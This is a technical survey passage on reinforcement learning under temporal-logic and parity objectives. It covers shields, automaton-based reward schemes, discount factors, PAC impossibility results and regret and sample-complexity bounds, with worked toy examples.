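An end component that is not good can still contain good ones. When it does, the agent explores for a limited time, then tries to reach the good component with the best estimated average. It cannot keep exploring the whole component, because it may have to pass through an odd priority each time it moves between the good ones. This gives the following guarantees for any ε and γ above 0.

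| Parity holds | End component | Average payoff | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| on every run | good | optimal with probability at least 1 − γ | infinite |
| on every run | contains a good one | within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − γ | infinite |
| with probability 1 | good | optimal with probability 1 | infinite |
| with probability 1 | good | within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − γ | finite |
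| with probability 1 | contains a good one | within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − γ | finite |

"Best" means the highest expected average in the component among policies that give the same parity guarantee and are chosen with knowledge of the model. Křetínský and colleagues show with small examples that none of these combinations can be improved in general. In an MDP with several separate end components, the theorems give the same guarantees for the component in which the agent ends up. They do not guarantee that this component is the best one, because the agent may have to leave a component for good to learn what is achievable in the next.

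These guarantees also hold only in the limit. The agent may earn very little during a long learning phase, and the theorems give no bound on the time between visits to the required priority. The method has to build a model of the environment. Some later methods do not, including one by Kazemi and colleagues that also ranks satisfying the specification above maximising the average reward.

### Shielding

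Safety requirements allow a simpler way to combine learning with a guarantee. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues (2018) proposed a shield, a filter between the learning agent and its environment that blocks unsafe actions. An algorithm computes the shield by starting with all states that do not violate the requirement and repeatedly removing those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set. The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the remaining states.

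A shield for the original courier would block the move into the pit and allow everything else. The agent could use any learning algorithm and be safe from the first step, even while its estimates were poor. The shield does not depend on the rewards or the exact probabilities, but it needs a correct model of which transitions are possible. If the model omitted a patch of ice beside the pit, the shield could permit a fatal move.

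For safety, the designer can compute the shield first and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. This separation fails for parity because one more step in the field never violates the objective, though staying there forever does. A shield could force a visit after at most eight steps in the field, but that would limit the courier's average to at most 0.8.

Křetínský and colleagues point out that turning parity into safety can lower the average by far more than this, as the courier with passengers illustrates. A shield with finite memory that guarantees parity on every run must set a fixed limit on the number of rides without an inspection. If the courier keeps giving rides, it will exceed any such limit with probability 1 and have to park forever, so its average is 0 whichever learning algorithm it uses. With growing patience, it averages 1 with a probability as close to 1 as the designer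 likes.

Part of their own method nevertheless works like a shield. Before learning begins, it removes the states from which the agent cannot guarantee parity, which prevents every irreversible mistake. The agent could still violate parity by forever postponing what the objective requires, so it has to control this risk while it learns.

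## 2014 to 2020: the first rewards built from temporal specifications

Both a shield and the method of Křetínský and colleagues need a correct map of the possible transitions, but much reinforcement learning software works without one. Q-learning, the best-known example, estimates the future reward for each state and action, assuming the agent takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Researchers call such algorithms model-free because they never estimate the transition probabilities.

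From 2014, several groups tried to use existing learning algorithms to find policies that meet ω-regular requirements. A program translates the requirement into an automaton, and the agent learns on the product of the automaton and the environment. The agent can follow this product step by step, without computing all of it in advance. The designer must then choose rewards so that any policy that maximises them also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, without knowing the transition probabilities.

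### Why a reward for every visit fails

Suppose the automaton marks some states as accepting, and the agent must visit them infinitely often. The obvious reward is 1 for each visit.

Suppose the agent has two actions. With probability 0.9, action A leads at once to a loop that visits an accepting state at every step; otherwise it leads into a pit. Action B always leads to the same loop, but takes 20 steps. B is the right choice because it meets the requirement with probability 1. With discount factor γ, however, A is worth 0.9/(1 − γ) and B is worth γ²⁰/(1 − γ), so the learner prefers A unless γ exceeds 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 90 and B about 82.

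A designer who knew these numbers could raise γ. But if B took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.9995, and the agent has yet to learn how long the detour is.

Even when γ is close to 1, the obvious reward has a second fault. It measures how often accepting transitions occur, but the requirement is only that they occur infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 1/2 probability of taking one at every step and otherwise never takes any. The first policy is better because it always meets the requirement, but its average reward is 0.1, while the second policy's expected average is 0.5.

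### Rewards from Rabin automata

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) was the first attempt to build rewards from temporal specifications. It used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every ω-regular requirement. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets, each with a good set G and a bad set B. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. The method gave a positive reward for states in G and a negative one for states in B. It trained a separate policy for each pair and then checked whether any of them met the requirement with probability 1.

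They stated a theorem to support this. If some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy will also do so when the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

In their first test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. Its moves were unreliable. An attempt to go to the upper right took it right or up with probability 0.4 each and left it in place otherwise. The product had 150 states, and the agent learned a suitable policy in 600 trials of 200 steps. The second test concerned the signals at two road junctions, with 320 traffic states, 37 automaton states and therefore 11,840 product states. The researchers computed a controller from an inaccurate traffic model and improved it by learning on the true one. The result often met the requirement in simulation,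 which the original controller had not done. (Their algorithm did estimate transition probabilities, but the rewards would work equally well with a model-free learner.)

Both tests used automata with a single pair. Hahn and colleagues showed that the theorem fails with two pairs. Their counterexample has four cells in a square. In each cell, the agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. It starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must eventually stay forever in either of the other two cells. Going once and then resting succeeds with probability 1.

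These two cells belong to different Rabin pairs, however, and under the rewards for one pair, staying in the other pair's cell counts as a failure. A learner that lands in the other pair's cell therefore moves on and risks entering the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, the best policy for either pair succeeds with probability only 2/3. The proof had relied on the assumption that a single pair would work for every place where a successful run might settle.

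A second counterexample has one pair with an empty bad set, so no penalty can help. A safe action always leads to success, while a risky one may lead to more frequent rewards. The learner chooses the risky action if it leads to those rewards with probability above 1/2.

### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues avoided both problems by changing the automaton and the reward. They used limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can express every requirement, unlike deterministic ones. A Büchi automaton has only accepting transitions to repeat and no bad ones to avoid, so there are no pairs to choose between. A limit-deterministic automaton may make nondeterministic choices at first, but it becomes deterministic before it takes any accepting transition, like the earlier automaton for "requests eventually stop". In the product, each of these choices becomes an extra action for the agent.

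For a parity objective, the agent also guesses only once, by declaring at some point which even priority will be the smallest to occur infinitely often. From then on, each visit to that priority counts as accepting, and a visit to any smaller priority makes the automaton reject the run permanently.

At each accepting transition, the training run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the run ends this way, and nothing if it continues. Rewards are not discounted, so the expected reward is the probability that the run ever ends this way. Runs end at random only during training, and the trained agent follows its policy forever.

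Action A now earns 0.9 and action B earns 1, whatever the value of ζ. Delay and frequency no longer matter, so a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps earns 1, while one that, with probability 1/2, accepts at every step forever earns 0.5.

To see why this works in general, fix a positional policy on the product. Let a be the probability that the run accepts, and p the probability that the agent receives the reward. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. If the set contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often. The probability that the agent has not received the reward after k such transitions is ζᵏ, which tends to zero, so the agent receives the reward with probability 1. If the set contains no accepting transition, the agent cannot receive the reward there.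 So p is at least a.

The only way for p to exceed a is that some runs end with a reward before they would have settled in a set without accepting transitions. A run that takes k accepting transitions before settling has a probability of 1 − ζᵏ of ending at one of them, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaging over all runs gives

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)·f,

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. There are finitely many positional policies. Let δ be the difference between the best acceptance probability and the next best, and let F be the largest f of any policy. Once (1 − ζ)·F is smaller than δ, no inferior policy can earn as much as the best one. Every policy that maximises the reward then also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement.

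If some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. Such a policy earns 1, and a policy earns 1 only if it has no chance of settling in a set without accepting transitions.

For the machine with random faults, Puri's rewards needed a repair bonus that depended on the success rate. With random endings, an agent that declares "repairs will recur" and keeps attempting them earns 1, whether one attempt in ten succeeds or one in a hundred. An agent that only restarts can at best declare that faults have stopped, which earns the reward only if the run ends before the next fault. At ζ = 0.99, it earns about 0.09 on average.

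### Choosing the ending probability

When no policy is certain to succeed, ζ can be too low. Suppose a courier must visit depots infinitely often and can take one of two roads. The first passes ten depots once each and ends in a pit, so it never meets the requirement. The second leads to a permanent depot with probability 1/2 and to the pit otherwise. The expected reward is 1 − ζ¹⁰ on the first road and 1/2 on the second. At ζ = 0.9 the first road earns 0.65, so the learner wrongly prefers it. At ζ = 0.99 that road earns only about 0.10, and the learner takes the second. The threshold, about 0.93, depends on the map, as the threshold for γ did with the obvious reward.

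No fixed ζ is therefore right for every environment. For this reason, in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) class such rewards as relaxed versions of LTL. They also prove that, for most LTL requirements, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from finitely many samples without further assumptions. One such assumption is the lower bound on certain probabilities that Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) use in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*.

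An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows that ζ can matter in practice even when the theorem allows any value. In a model with 41 states, one action leads down a chain full of accepting transitions to a dead end. The other leads down a chain with none to a loop that accepts forever. The second action succeeds with probability 1, so it earns more for every ζ. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, the first action earns 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, a difference too small for Q-learning to detect. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with a low ζ, the learner's estimates for the two actions were equal, so it chose at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, its success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for the first action was still falling after the jump, and it reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

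A high ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful agent takes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions to receive its first reward. In a short follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) removed this delay by giving a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, while still ending the run with probability 1 − ζ each time. Since each accepting transition has the same chance of ending the run, the probability that the run ends this way is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions. The expected new total is therefore the expected old reward divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

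### The first tests

Hahn and colleagues tested the original scheme with Q-learning and similar methods on 21 models, using their own tool, Mungojerrie. The models had between 3 and 122 states, and the automata between 1 and 25. The models included both counterexamples to the Rabin rewards, a grid and a traffic network from Sadigh and colleagues, and standard exercises such as crossing a frozen lake. A model checker with full knowledge of each model confirmed the probabilities the learner found. For 19 of the models, the best possible probability was 1. It was 0.823 for a small frozen lake and 0.5 for the remaining model.

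These models are tiny, and a model checker could have solved them all directly. The researchers used them to test whether the rewards led the learner to the right policy, which they could verify only because they already knew what that policy was.

The tests also revealed a problem with not discounting rewards. A state may have one action that accepts and returns to the same state, and another that returns without accepting. Both have value 1, because an agent that wastes a step can still accept later, but an agent that always chooses the second action never accepts. Mungojerrie therefore chose at random among the actions with the highest value, so that the agent kept taking each of them.

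### Two discount factors

In 2018 Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening also derived rewards from limit-deterministic automata. They gave a constant reward in accepting states and used a constant discount factor, which brings back the problem of actions A and B. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues made the discount factor depend on the state. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and future rewards are multiplied by γ_B. In any other state, it receives no reward and future rewards are multiplied by γ, which is much closer to 1 than γ_B.

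If γ were exactly 1, time would pass without cost between accepting states. A run with infinitely many accepting visits would score

(1 − γ_B)·(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

however far apart the visits were. Discounting by γ_B at each accepting visit has the same effect on the expected score as ending the run there with probability 1 − γ_B, so this is the scheme of Hahn and colleagues in another form, with γ_B in place of ζ.

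Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ slightly below 1 so that the learner converges. An agent that accepts every n steps then scores roughly

1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

This approaches 1 only if 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. They prove that, under this condition, the expected score of every policy tends to its probability of success as both factors tend to 1, and that once the factors are close enough to 1, the same policies maximize both.

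The table compares the three kinds of reward on the two earlier problems. The obvious reward uses γ = 0.99 and is scaled by 1 − γ, and random endings use ζ = 0.99. The reward with two discount factors uses the values from the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999.

| Policy | Probability of success | Reward for every visit | Random endings | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
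| Action A | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Action B | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.9998 |
| Accepts every ten steps for certain | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Accepts at every step with probability 1/2, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With the same two factors, however, an agent that accepts once every 1,000 steps scores only about 0.50, although it is certain to succeed. A task with such long cycles needs a γ even closer to 1.

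Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, each on a map of 20 cells. A robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. The first robot had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there without touching an unsafe one. The product had 80 states. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the robot had learned to take a longer route that succeeded with probability 1 instead of the shortest route, which had a 20% chance of touching an unsafe cell.

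The second robot worked in a nursery. It had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. If it bumped into the wall beside the baby, the baby woke up and the robot had to notify an adult. If the baby stayed asleep, the robot was not allowed to disturb the adult. The automaton had 47 states, and the product had 940. The robot again learned a suitable policy in 100,000 episodes, this time of up to 1,000 steps. Most of the 940 states come from the rules about whom to visit next, and those rules would be hard to express by hand as a reward.

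### A discount factor of exactly 1

Several later methods used the two-factor reward but allowed γ to equal 1, which makes the score of a successful run exactly 1. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presented one such method, which generalised the product and the discounting and gave better rules for choosing the parameters. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) identified a problem with allowing γ to equal 1.

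Learning algorithms such as Q-learning search for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Suppose one action leads to an accepting state and another to a non-accepting state, and both states repeat forever. The equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B·V, which gives V = 1. For the non-accepting state, the equation with γ = 1 is V = V, which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, but if the learner arrives at 2, it chooses the action leading to the non-accepting state, because 2 is greater than 1.

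Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned that if all the estimates start at 1, undiscounted Q-learning can never lower them. Xuan and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution, the correct one, if γ is below 1 or if the value is 0 in every set of states that the agent cannot leave and that contains no accepting state. The agent doesn't know these sets in advance. If the estimates are stored in a table, starting every entry at 0 is enough, because the entries for the pit then never change. A neural network's estimates for the pit may not stay at 0, because adjusting the estimate for one state also changes those for others.

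With γ = 1, updates also no longer shrink the error at every state, and the usual convergence proofs require that they do. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) addresses this second problem. The problem matters less if γ stays below 1, as in the original proposal, but the score then falls slightly with every step between accepting visits. Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting by translating a class of requirements into average rewards, which also removes the need to reset the environment during training.

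### Guesses that mislead the learner

These rewards depend on the automaton's guesses, which the agent has to make without seeing the future. With some automata, the agent can't keep guessing correctly. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but has to guess each letter before reading it. Any agent meets this requirement, because every sequence has a successful series of guesses. But if a fair coin determines the letters, the probability of guessing right forever is 0, so the learner would never find a policy with a positive acceptance probability.

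An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of meeting the requirement. Deterministic automata have this property because they have no nondeterministic choices. Limit-deterministic automata built by the usual constructions also have it.

Guessing is harmless in the second case because the agent can wait until the run has settled, when it can know which events will recur. For example, it can safely declare that requests have stopped once no more can occur. Waiting does not help against an opponent, who could send one more request after the declaration and then none. The run would then meet the requirement, but the automaton would reject it.

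Some automata that are good for MDPs are much easier to learn with than others. A model checker works backwards from the states where acceptance is certain, so extra guesses add little work, but a learner starts by acting at random and must guess right by chance before it receives any reward. Hahn and colleagues identify three properties that make an automaton easier to learn with.

The first approach is to offer few choices at a time, using "slim" automata, which never have more than two options for the same input. In one test with the same settings for both automata, the agent learned the best policy with a slim automaton of 275 states but failed with a limit-deterministic one of only 7.

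It also helps if the automaton prevents the agent from guessing too early. In another test, the agent picks one of five boxes at each step and removes a chocolate if any are left. Each box starts with 12, and the total must eventually stay odd forever. The agent can achieve this by emptying one box, making the total odd, and then picking the empty box forever. While it removes chocolates, the total alternates between odd and even, so an agent allowed to commit at the first odd total can easily commit too soon. The slim automaton requires two odd totals in a row, which can happen only if the agent has just picked an empty box. With this one additional automaton state, the agent learns reliably.

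The third property is that the automaton lets the agent correct a wrong guess. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a cart that balances a pole, with a neural network as the learner. The agent had to keep the pole upright and the cart on the track. It also had to either reach a point after which label x always held or see label y again and again. The labels alternated on the left two thirds of the track. The right third always had label y, but the cart could reach it only by crossing a barrier, and a third of the attempts failed. They trained the agent with a limit-deterministic automaton, a slim one, and one they had designed by hand to let the agent recover from mistakes. The learning curves differed under identical learning settings, so the choice of automaton affects learning even when the automata express the same requirement.

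An ordinary translation tool can produce automata that are good for MDPs, without a special construction. Given 1,000 random LTL formulas, one such tool produced deterministic automata for 315. Automatic checks showed that another 115 of its automata were nondeterministic but still good for MDPs.

### Neural networks that take formulas as instructions

All the methods so far train one policy for one requirement. If the designer changes the formula, the automaton changes too, and the agent has to learn again. Deep learning made it possible to train a single network that takes the requirement as an input. In 2021, Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LTL2Action, which encodes the formula with a neural network and rewrites the formula after each step to state what remains to be done. It could follow formulas that were not in its training data, but only for tasks whose success or failure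 can be determined after finitely many steps.

DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, extends this to tasks that never end. It translates a new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists routes through it that lead to an accepting cycle. Each route becomes a sequence of instructions, each with something to reach and something to avoid. For "visit A and B infinitely often and never enter C", the agent has to reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C, and repeat. The network trains on many random sequences, so it can follow new ones without further training. When the automaton offers several routes, the agent picks the one the network gives the highest value.

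So besides issuing rewards, the automaton now breaks an endless task into steps that a network can learn separately and combine in new ways. Jackermeier and Abate tested the method in grid worlds and on simulated robots that move continuously, whose states cannot be listed in a table. The proofs for random endings and two discount factors do not apply here, because they assume that the learner finds an optimal policy. If the network overestimates a route's chance of success, the agent may choose it over one that is more likely to succeed.

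## 2021 to 2026: what cannot be learned from samples, and under which assumptions it can

The rewards built from automata lead a learner to the right policy in the limit if the designer chooses the discount factors or the ending probability well. But the designer also needs to know when training can stop. The standard answer in learning theory is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown beforehand. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted reward.

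### Two levers

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL requirement has a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Stay in the field for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "reach the depot eventually", "never enter the pit" and "visit the depot infinitely often" are not. A prefix-independent objective that some runs satisfy and others violate is never finitary, because a run can still satisfy or violate it after any finite beginning. So no such parity objective that LTL can express has a PAC guarantee.

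The proof uses two models. In both, an agent is in a room with two levers, A and B. Each pull opens that lever's door with probability p and otherwise does nothing, and the agent cannot return through either door. In the first model, lever A opens the door to a goal and lever B opens the door to a dead end. In the second, the levers are swapped. An agent that always pulls A reaches the goal with probability 1 in the first model and with probability 0 in the second.

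Until a door opens, the two models look exactly the same. The probability that N pulls open no door is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner has to choose a policy without any useful information. Under every policy a door eventually opens with probability 1, and the choice of lever does not affect when. A policy's success probabilities in the two models therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 it can be nearly optimal in only one of them. In at least one model, the learner then fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. To keep this below δ, it needs

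N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 pulls if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number fixed in advance is enough. A generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request, does not help either.

The same two models show that "never reach the dead end" has no PAC guarantee. For other requirements, Yang and colleagues look for a run that repeats a loop forever, but whose verdict would be reversed by a different ending after any number of rounds. Every requirement that is not finitary has such a run. For example, a courier that tours between field and depot forever satisfies "visit the depot infinitely often", but one that drives into the pit after any number of tours violates it. In the general construction, one door lets the agent continue the loop forever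 and the other leads to the ending that reverses the verdict.

They also tested existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, on the levers with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. A designer who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples how likely the learned policy is to be nearly optimal.

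Learning in the limit is still possible, although the designer can't say in advance when the learner will have succeeded. A learner that keeps pulling levers will, with probability 1, eventually see a door open, and from then on it knows which lever to pull. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) settled an open question by proving that a learner can find optimal policies in the limit for all ω-regular objectives by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems.

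### Why a change of reward does not help

In parallel work, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that safety and reachability requirements have no PAC guarantee. It also studied whether a designer can avoid the problem by converting the requirement into a reward. It defines a sampling-based reduction as a conversion of one learning task into another that a program can simulate using only samples from the first. Examples include running an automaton alongside the environment and ending the run at random, because neither requires knowing the transition probabilities.

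A reduction is robust if nearly optimal policies for the new task are also nearly optimal for the original one. Alur and colleagues proved that no robust sampling-based reduction turns safety or reachability requirements into discounted rewards. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee for the reward may therefore return a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward but far from optimal for the original requirement.

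Yang and colleagues conjectured that the relaxed objectives used in practice have PAC guarantees once the designer fixes their parameters. This is true of the reward with two discount factors if both are below 1, because every step is then discounted. It is false for random endings without discounting. For any fixed ending probability, always pulling the correct lever earns 1 and always pulling the other earns 0, however small p is, so the two-lever argument still applies.

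### The gain can jump too

Mean payoff has the same weakness. Suppose the courier makes its usual tours of eight steps in the field followed by a trip to the depot and back, but the road is icy and each trip ends in the pit with probability p. The gain is 0.8 if p is 0, but if p is positive, however small, the courier ends up in the pit with probability 1 and the gain is 0. No finite number of safe trips can show which value is correct. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, make the same point with an example in which an agent earns 1 for every step in its initial state, and the same policies are optimal for the mean payoff and for the safety requirement "never leave".

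With γ = 0.99, the courier's discounted sum drops only from 80.8 without ice to 80.0 if p is 0.001, because the pit usually comes so late that it hardly affects the sum. Small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the discounted sum, which is why PAC guarantees are possible.

This insensitivity matters when the learner has a choice of roads. Suppose there is also a safe road that takes one extra step in each direction. Tours on it take 12 steps and have a gain of 2/3. The discounted score is still higher on the icy road whenever γ² is below 1 − p. If p is 0.001, this holds for every γ up to about 0.9995, so a learner that maximises its discounted score at γ = 0.99 takes the icy road and eventually drives into the pit.

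Since p is unknown, the designer can't choose a γ that is certain to be high enough. Raising γ also increases the number of samples needed for each state and action, which grows like 1/(1 − γ)³ for a given ε, so a horizon ten times as long requires a thousand times as many samples.

### What the designer has to know

If the designer knows a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, the learner can rule out transitions it has not seen after enough trials. For example, if the bound is 0.01 and an action can lead to a certain state, the chance that 1,375 trials of the action never lead there is below one in a million. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, 2022) combines such a bound with a generative model to obtain guarantees for LTL. Křetínský and colleagues had used the same kind of bound in 2018 to learn during a single run.

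Knowing which transitions are possible also helps but is not enough. Suppose either lever can open either door. When a door opens, the better lever leads to the goal with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The two models now have the same possible transitions, but if p is tiny, a learner still needs about 1/p pulls before it sees anything informative. The designer also has to know roughly how long runs take to settle into their final behaviour.

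Perez and colleagues measure this with a recurrence time, T. For a fixed positional policy, T is the number of steps the run needs to settle in a set of recurring states and visit each of them twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest of these times over all positional policies. After T steps, the run so far usually shows which states will recur.

Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold k, the algorithm assumes that the action satisfies the objective with certainty. It computes the best positional policy under these assumptions, follows it for T steps, and updates the counts. The optimism makes the agent try actions that it knows too little about. When the current policy can no longer reach any such action within T steps, the algorithm stops. The number of steps spent on policies that are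 not nearly optimal is at most proportional to

|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

This is polynomial but can be very large. In one test, an agent on a small grid with a trap had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a policy within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and concluded that k may be larger than necessary.

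If the designer knows only the smallest transition probability, another formula gives an upper bound on T. On this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. A lower bound on the probabilities is therefore enough for a guarantee in theory, but a good estimate of T is far more useful.

### Counting the losses during learning

A bound on regret limits how badly the agent performs while it is learning, which a PAC guarantee does not. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) defines regret as the sum, over all training episodes, of the difference between the best possible success probability and that of the policy in use. If the best probability is 0.9 and the first three policies succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the regret after three episodes is 0.6.

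Earlier regret bounds for average reward mostly covered communicating MDPs, where the agent can get from any state to any other. In 2008, Peter Auer, Thomas Jaksch and Ronald Ortner bounded the regret over N steps by roughly D·|S|·√(|A|·N), where the diameter D is the largest expected time the agent needs to get between two states by the fastest route. A product with an automaton usually has no finite diameter, even if the environment does. For example, after the courier has entered a forbidden region, the automaton stays in "violated" forever. In 2018, Ronan Fruit and others extended regret bounds to some MDPs that are not communicating, but the agent must start among states to which it can keep returning, and in a product it often cannot return to its starting state.

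Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent restart. Their method first uses a known lower bound on the transition probabilities to identify the possible transitions. From these it computes the end components of the product, which reduces the LTL requirement to reaching the accepting components while avoiding the others. In each episode, the agent follows the best policy under the most favourable probabilities compatible with its data. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or a deadline passes, and the agent returns to the start whenever it enters a component from which it cannot succeed. The deadlines are long enough for slow episodes to become rare but short enough to limit the time each one takes.

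Regret after K episodes grows like √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many episodes halve the average loss. In tests on a grid, the method converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. But the constant in front of √K depends on the deadlines, and the worst-case bound on the deadlines contains the smallest transition probability raised to the power −|S|. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, that factor is about 240 million. The deadlines the algorithm sets can be much shorter than this bound.

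### Leaks and rare returns

Wagner and colleagues determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples of each state-action pair a learner needs if it has a generative model. In their table comparing several objectives, B is the longest expected time that any deterministic positional policy takes to settle into its recurring states. H is the bias span, a measure of how much the agent's initial advantage can vary between states. For repeated visits, p is the smallest nonzero transition probability inside a maximal end component, meaning one not contained in a larger end component.

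| Objective | Samples per state and action | To be known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | nothing about the transitions |
| Reach a goal | B/ε² | B |
| Mean payoff | (H + B)/ε² | B and H |
| Visit a target infinitely often | 1/p + B/ε² | B and p |

B must be large enough to cover failures that are unlikely on any one tour. If each ten-step tour on the icy road ends in the pit with probability 0.001, the courier takes about 10,000 steps to settle there, so B is at least that large. A designer who assumes that B is below 1,000 has ruled out this kind of failure.

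The extra term 1/p comes from rare returns. Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin, which sends it to a permanent depot or to the pit, or enter a corridor with a locked door. Each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability β, and the agent returns to the corridor after visiting the depot behind the door. If β is positive, the corridor is better, because the agent visits that depot infinitely often with probability 1. If β is 0, the coin is better, with a success probability of 1/2. The agent settles almost immediately in either case, so B is small and does not help. Distinguishing the two cases takes about 1/p attempts, where p is a known lower bound on β when β is positive.

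For mean payoff, this distinction hardly matters. If the agent earns 1 for each step at a depot, the corridor has a gain of about β, so the agent loses almost nothing by overlooking a very small β. The 1/p term disappears because very rare events hardly affect an average, although they can determine whether a Büchi objective is met.

Wagner and colleagues also allow a constraint, such as visiting a charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9, which can change the kind of policy the agent needs. Suppose a jump leads to a permanent goal or to the pit with probability 1/2 each, and the agent may enter the pit with probability at most 0.1. It should jump with probability 0.2. If it repeats this random choice at every step, it eventually jumps with probability 1, so it has to choose once, at the start, and stick to the decision. In general, an optimal policy can be a single random choice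 between two positional policies that may themselves randomise.

The method finds the maximal end components from the samples, shrinks each to a single state, and solves the remaining problem as one of reaching a goal. If the designer doesn't know B or p, the program can repeat the method, each time with more samples, a larger guess for B and a smaller ε. The policies then converge to an optimal one with probability 1, but there is no guarantee at any fixed time.

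### Average reward when the past fades

Much work on average reward assumes that the agent's starting point soon stops mattering. In the simplest version, the agent's next state is drawn with probability at least β from one fixed distribution, whatever its current state and action. The courier's pit violates this assumption if the fixed distribution must give every state positive probability, because no action leads out of the pit.

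Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, need this property only over several steps and under one known reference policy. Their algorithm penalises departures from that policy, so the learner keeps enough of the policy's tendency to move between states. In the one-step case, their Q-learning needs at most about |S|·|A|/(β⁵ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches an earlier bound. For β = 0.1, the factor 1/β⁵ is 100,000.

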